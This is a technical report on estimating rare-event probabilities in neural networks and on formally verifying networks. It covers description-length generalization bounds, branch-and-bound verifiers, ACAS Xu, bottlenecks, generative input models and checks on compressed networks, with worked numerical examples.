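ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring a probability this small by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A worst-case proof based only on the three probabilities could guarantee only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, since the conditions might always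 occur together. The estimate that assumes independence is far more informative, but it would be too low by a factor of a trillion if the conditions did always occur together.

ARC's matching sampling principle states that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that can make such estimates at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* calls this a conjecture. The explanation need not be small or readable, because only an algorithm needs to use it. ARC therefore does not rely on networks having the kind of simple structure that Gross and colleagues used.

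So far, the clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a perceptron's average output without running it on any input, by following the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. For example, if two independent inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 receives a signal with a standard deviation of 5. After ReLU, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Deeper in the network, the signals are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks cumulants, which describe how the signals depart from a normal distribution.

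For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. In theory, its advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when high accuracy is required, but it performs worse with depth. It does especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as N random samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, where sampling would usually find no cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimized it for real hardware.

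Assuming that errors are unrelated is reasonable when the weights are random. Training creates connections that break this assumption, and ARC says the method would need information about which ones to track. One possibility is to supply a compressed description of the trained weights and treat whatever it leaves out as random. Compression would then help predict behaviour, but ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated and has not yet extended the method to trained networks in general.

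### Guarantees from a short description

The description-length bound from the start of the report requires no explanation of how the network works. For a description of K bits and n training examples, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is short. For a single network chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). There are at most 2^K networks with descriptions of K bits, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most 2^K e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

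Suppose K is 80,000 bits, n is a million examples and δ is 0.05. The numerator is 55,452 + 3, and dividing by two million gives 0.0277. The square root is about 0.17, so a network with a training error of 2% has a true error of at most about 19%, with 95% confidence. A description of 80,000 bits can hold only 5,000 16-bit numbers. Halving the 0.17 requires four times as many examples or a description a quarter as long.

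A complete language model with seven billion weights at 4 bits each takes 28 billion bits to describe, so a bound of 0.17 would require about 350 billion independent examples. Language models train on trillions of tokens, but tokens from the same document are not independent. The earlier bound for TinyLoRA keeps K small by counting only the 13 trained numbers, but it applies only to mathematical problems like those in training.

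The formula also applies to the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Each has 8,320 weights, or 266,240 bits at 32 bits per weight. With 384,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is 0.49, which guarantees an accuracy of about 51%. If 16 bits per weight were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, the guarantee would rise to about 65%, close to that of the sub-cubic proofs. This guarantee would take almost no computation but would hold only with 95% confidence.

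Fresh test data would do better than either. With 100,000 new random inputs, the same reasoning with K = 0 puts the true accuracy within about 0.4 percentage points of the test result. Testing is therefore the better choice for this transformer if only average accuracy on random inputs matters. But a compact proof also identifies groups of inputs on which the network is certain to be right, so it still gives a guarantee if some inputs become more common than they were in training.

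## Formal verification of networks with few inputs or a narrow bottleneck

The proofs about the four-number transformer depended on researchers first working out how it finds its answer, but general-purpose verifiers don't need such an explanation. They take a network, a set of inputs and a property, and either prove that the property holds for the whole set, find an input that violates it, or run out of time. The low-dimensional structures that help them most are a small number of input variables or a narrow layer that all the information must pass through.

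### Bounds and case splits

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 1). Its output is A − B, and we want to prove that this never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, but a verifier doesn't know that in advance. It can try three things:

1. **Intervals.** A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so A − B is at most 1. This is too weak.
2. **Straight-line bounds.** A neuron is undecided if its input z can be negative or positive. When z lies between l and u, the neuron's output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of its graph. For A this gives (x + 1)/2. B is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1. Together, these put A − B at no more than 0.75, which is still too weak.
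3. **A case split.** If x is at least 0, A equals x, and the bounds on B limit the output to 0.5. If x is at most 0, A is zero and the output cannot be positive. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Branch-and-bound verifiers repeat these steps wherever the bounds are too weak. In the worst case, n undecided neurons lead to 2ⁿ cases, but here one split was enough for two neurons. Tighter bounds can also decide neurons' states before any splitting. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) give an example with three neurons, and up to eight cases, that a verifier can prove without splitting.

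When a verifier reports that a property fails, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. But when it reports that the property holds, the user has to trust the verifier, which may contain bugs or make rounding errors. Some verifiers therefore write out the whole tree of cases, with a contradiction for each, so that a separate program can check it. These records are very large. Isac and colleagues removed steps that the proof didn't need, which shrank the records by 37–82% on average.

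### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) describes six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, followed by five outputs that score "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. With 50 neurons per layer, a network has 13,305 weights and offsets. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the table.

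One standard property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is far away and much slower. The limit is an upper bound because these networks select the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers had proved the property for most of the 45 networks by 2017.

When a network has five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving each range three times gives 32,768 boxes, and more neurons are decided within each small box. In the example above, neuron A is decided once x is restricted to values between 0 and 1. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, halving each range just once would give about 10²³⁶ boxes.

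Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of neuron states can occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. Fifty such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the about 10¹⁵ conceivable on-off combinations of 50 neurons. Later layers divide these regions further, so even the ACAS Xu networks are not trivial to verify.

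### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool earns 10 points for each correct result and loses 150 for each wrong one. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound, came first.

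ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, but others are much larger. One uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. If only one pixel can change, most of the network's neurons may be known to be active or inactive before the search begins, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

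Attention is another obstacle to verification. The α,β-CROWN team also contributed two vision transformers, which it limited to two or three layers for this reason. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Rounding also complicates the scoring of verification contests. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input conditions, so one tool could appear to refute another's correct proof. In 2026, the organizers required counterexamples to satisfy those conditions exactly.

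### A direct test of bottleneck size

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures how many properties two verifiers can prove as the width of a bottleneck varies. The paper's method, VSCAN, checks systems that send images by radio. An encoder compresses each image into 16, 32 or 64 numbers for transmission, a decoder reconstructs the image, and a classifier labels the result. The label must stay correct for every permitted combination of blur, channel noise and noise from an attacker.

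The experiments covered 300 properties for each size. They also included projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for noise that changes the label but can't prove that none exists.

| Numbers sent | Proved by NeuralSAT | Left undecided | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Left undecided | Attacks found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 45 | 98 | 95 | 106 |
| 32 | 13 | 192 | 13 | 189 | 95 |
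| 64 | 1 | 205 | 1 | 208 | 91 |

NeuralSAT proved half the properties at 16 dimensions and almost none at 64. As the dimension rose, it timed out on nearly all the properties it could no longer prove, and the number of attacks found fell slightly. The wider systems may be just as robust and only harder to verify, so the table doesn't establish Le and colleagues' conclusion that compact systems are more secure.

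The results differ when robustness does decline. In another test, as Le and colleagues raised the attacker's permitted power in two steps, NeuralSAT's proofs fell from 81 to 35 and the attacks found by PGD rose from 65 to 123.

Other things also changed with the bottleneck's width. The power limit applies to each transmitted number separately, so the attacker's noise vector can be twice as long with 64 numbers as with 16. Each width also needs its own encoder and decoder. At every width, only the strength of the blur varied in the image. The experiment therefore tests how the number of noisy coordinates affects verification. It doesn't show that a narrow bottleneck would make it feasible to let every pixel vary.

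The proofs also assume that the channel noise in each number stays within three standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, this holds 99.7% of the time for one number, about 96% of the time for 16 independent numbers at once, and 84% of the time for 64. A proof for the widest system, with 64 numbers, would not cover about one transmission in six.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

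Another way to reduce the number of inputs is to train a generative model that produces them from a smaller set of variables. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) uses this approach to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from 128-pixel camera images, with the goal of proving that the aircraft stays on the runway. The proof must cover a defined set of inputs, but nobody can write down which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway.

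They therefore trained a generator, a network that produces images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two account for remaining variation, such as which painted dashes are visible. Feeding the generator's image into the controller makes one combined network with four inputs. The proof then has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into small cells.
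2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angles that the combined network can output.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark the cells off the runway as unsafe. Then mark every cell from which some possible step leads to a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway, and that it moves close to the centre within seconds. The combined network has since become part of a benchmark in the verification competition.

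The guarantee holds only if the generator can produce every image the real camera takes. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. To check its coverage, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. This can reveal gaps, but even a small distance means the generator can't reproduce that image exactly, and the training images may not include a wet runway or a dirty lens. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of real images a system might encounter.

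A verified network can still behave badly on inputs outside the learned space. Suppose a controller computes x₁ + 10x₂, and every training image has x₂ = 0. The gradient for the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂, so plain gradient descent never changes that weight from its random starting value of 10. A generator that reproduces the training images perfectly also produces only images with x₂ = 0. A verifier can then prove that, for these images, the output stays between −1 and 1 whenever x₁ does. If a smudge on the lens makes x₂ equal to 0.5, it adds 5 to the output, but the proof is still correct because it doesn't cover the smudged image.

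### Verifying in an encoder's space

An encoder works in the opposite direction. It assigns every state of a system a point in a smaller space, so no state is missing, but many states share a point and may behave differently afterwards. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, found a way to account for these differences.

Their largest example is a robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its state has 26 dimensions, two for its position and 24 for distance readings in different directions. That is far too many for a direct grid. The encoder maps the state to a plane, and the method continues as follows:

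1. Enclose the images of the obstacles in the plane, using sampled points and a safety margin. The encoder is restricted to convex functions, which makes this practical. For the goal, keep only the part of the plane to which no state outside the goal can map.
2. Learn from data where each point in the plane can move next. The answer is a set of points, because different states share the same starting point. Enlarge the set by a bound on the learning error.
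3. Divide the plane into cells and record every cell that the robot could reach from each one.
4. Find the cells from which every possible path reaches the goal safely.

If a cell passes, the guarantee also holds, with more than 99.99% confidence, for every original 26-dimensional state that the encoder maps to that cell.

The result holds only within the region of states chosen at the start. It also assumes that the system's motion is smooth, with a known limit on how sharply it can vary. The user must know which states the system can reach in one step from the chosen region and have enough data to learn the motion accurately. Distance sensors may not satisfy the smoothness assumption, because a reading can jump when the sensor's line of sight passes the edge of an obstacle.

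The proof covered about 48% of the plane's area, but not necessarily 48% of the original states. Much of the rest may be safe but unproved. In one cell near an obstacle, Reed and colleagues found the starting points of both a safe and an unsafe path, so the encoder had merged states that the property distinguishes.

In a six-dimensional example without obstacles, the method proved that every state in the plane reaches the goal. A direct grid over all six dimensions took longer and proved this only for states already at the goal.

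### Reducing the network before the proof

A verifier can shrink the network rather than the input space before checking it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes groups of neurons with similar bounds and replaces their combined effect with an interval.

For example, suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1.0 and another's between 1.0 and 1.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their joint contribution is between 0.7 and 1.0. The verifier can delete both neurons and add "some number between 0.7 and 1.0" to the next layer. If everything else contributes at least −0.5, the total is at least 0.2, which proves that it is positive in the original network too.

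Reducing the network loses precision. If the property requires a total above 0.3, the reduced network appears to violate it even if the original doesn't. The verifier must then test the apparent counterexample on the original network and, if the original satisfies the property there, restore some neurons and try again. The reduced network also covers the original only on the chosen input set, because the intervals depend on that set. Elboher and colleagues want to make it possible to check both the proof about the reduced network and the proof that it covers the original. They have not yet measured how much time or space this saves.

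### Checking a compressed network against its original

Ordinary pruning and quantization provide no such interval, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the original and compressed networks behave alike. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with versions split into smaller components. Splitting often changed the vision models' answers near decision boundaries, where a small change to the input can change the label, but mostly left the language models' answers the same.

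One remedy is to verify the compressed network again, reusing parts of the old proof. MUC-G4 records the smallest combinations of neuron states that rule out a violation. In the example with output A − B, A being off is enough to rule out an output above 0.6, because the output is then −B, which cannot be positive. This holds however quantization changes the weights inside B, so the verifier can again discard the case where A is off after a quick check.

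Li and Li tested this on quantized ACAS Xu networks. In 94% of cases, at least 95% of the recorded combinations still held, and verification was on average 14 times faster than starting from scratch. For small digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections pruned, the average speedup was nine times, but verification was much slower in three cases. Both comparisons used a basic solver, so the speedup over a leading verifier could be smaller. The method proves only that the compressed network has the same property as the original, so the two may still differ in other ways.

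Another remedy is to bound the difference between their outputs. Analysing each network separately does this poorly. Suppose the original computes 10x and the compressed version 9.9x, for x between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges are −10 to 10 and −9.9 to 9.9, which would allow a difference of 19.9. Subtracting first gives 0.1x, so the true limit is 0.1. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, apply this idea layer by layer. Before each ReLU, and apart from changes in the offsets, the difference is

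(change in weights) × (original activation) + (compressed weights) × (difference so far)

The second term carries earlier errors forward, so the bound can still grow with depth.

SimCert also relaxes the requirement by guaranteeing the limit on the difference for only a chosen share of inputs, such as 99.99%. On an image classifier pruned by 1–15%, this let Li and colleagues certify pixel changes 9–20% larger than a worst-case method could, though the test varied only 30 pixels.

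The exceptions make up at most 0.01% of the inputs if all inputs in the region are equally likely. In use, some inputs may be more likely than others. An attacker would look for the exceptions, and a faulty sensor could produce the same one repeatedly.

### Inputs, neurons and rank

Reducing the number of inputs to a network shrinks the set that a proof must cover and makes it practical to split that set directly. A bottleneck in the middle of a network has the same benefit only for the layers after it. For example, a verifier could bound each of the 16 numbers in a bottleneck and then check the later layers for all values within those bounds, but it would still have to analyse the encoder, the layers before the bottleneck. The bounds would also include combinations of values that the encoder never produces.

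Removing an undecided neuron halves the worst-case number of cases that splitting can produce, while removing a neuron that the bounds had already decided only reduces the arithmetic. Quantization doesn't remove neurons, and pruning individual weights removes a neuron only if all its connections are pruned.

Low rank alone leaves both counts unchanged. Replacing a weight matrix with two thin ones reduces the computation needed for each bound but keeps the same ReLU neurons. Low rank can still limit which combinations of neuron states are possible. If 50 neurons receive 784 pixels through a matrix of exact rank five, they respond to only five combinations of pixels, so at most 2.4 million patterns of neuron states can occur, just as with five inputs. A verifier benefits only if it uses this fact, for example by splitting the ranges of those five combinations instead of the pixels. If the rank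 is only approximately low, the proof must also bound the effect of the small remaining weights, as in the stripe model.

### Where the specification comes from

Verification also requires a specification of what the network should do. This is easier to write when there are few dimensions and each has a known meaning. For example, an engineer can specify what should happen when an intruder is distant and slow, or that an aircraft must stay within the edges of a runway. Learned coordinates have no such meaning by default, so Reed and colleagues had to define the goal and obstacles in the original space and then map them into the plane.

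For image classifiers, researchers usually settle for proving that the label does not change when the pixels change slightly. This does not show that the label is right. For example, a network that has learned to classify birds by background might call a gull in a forest a landbird, and a verifier could prove that it gives the same wrong label to every nearby image.
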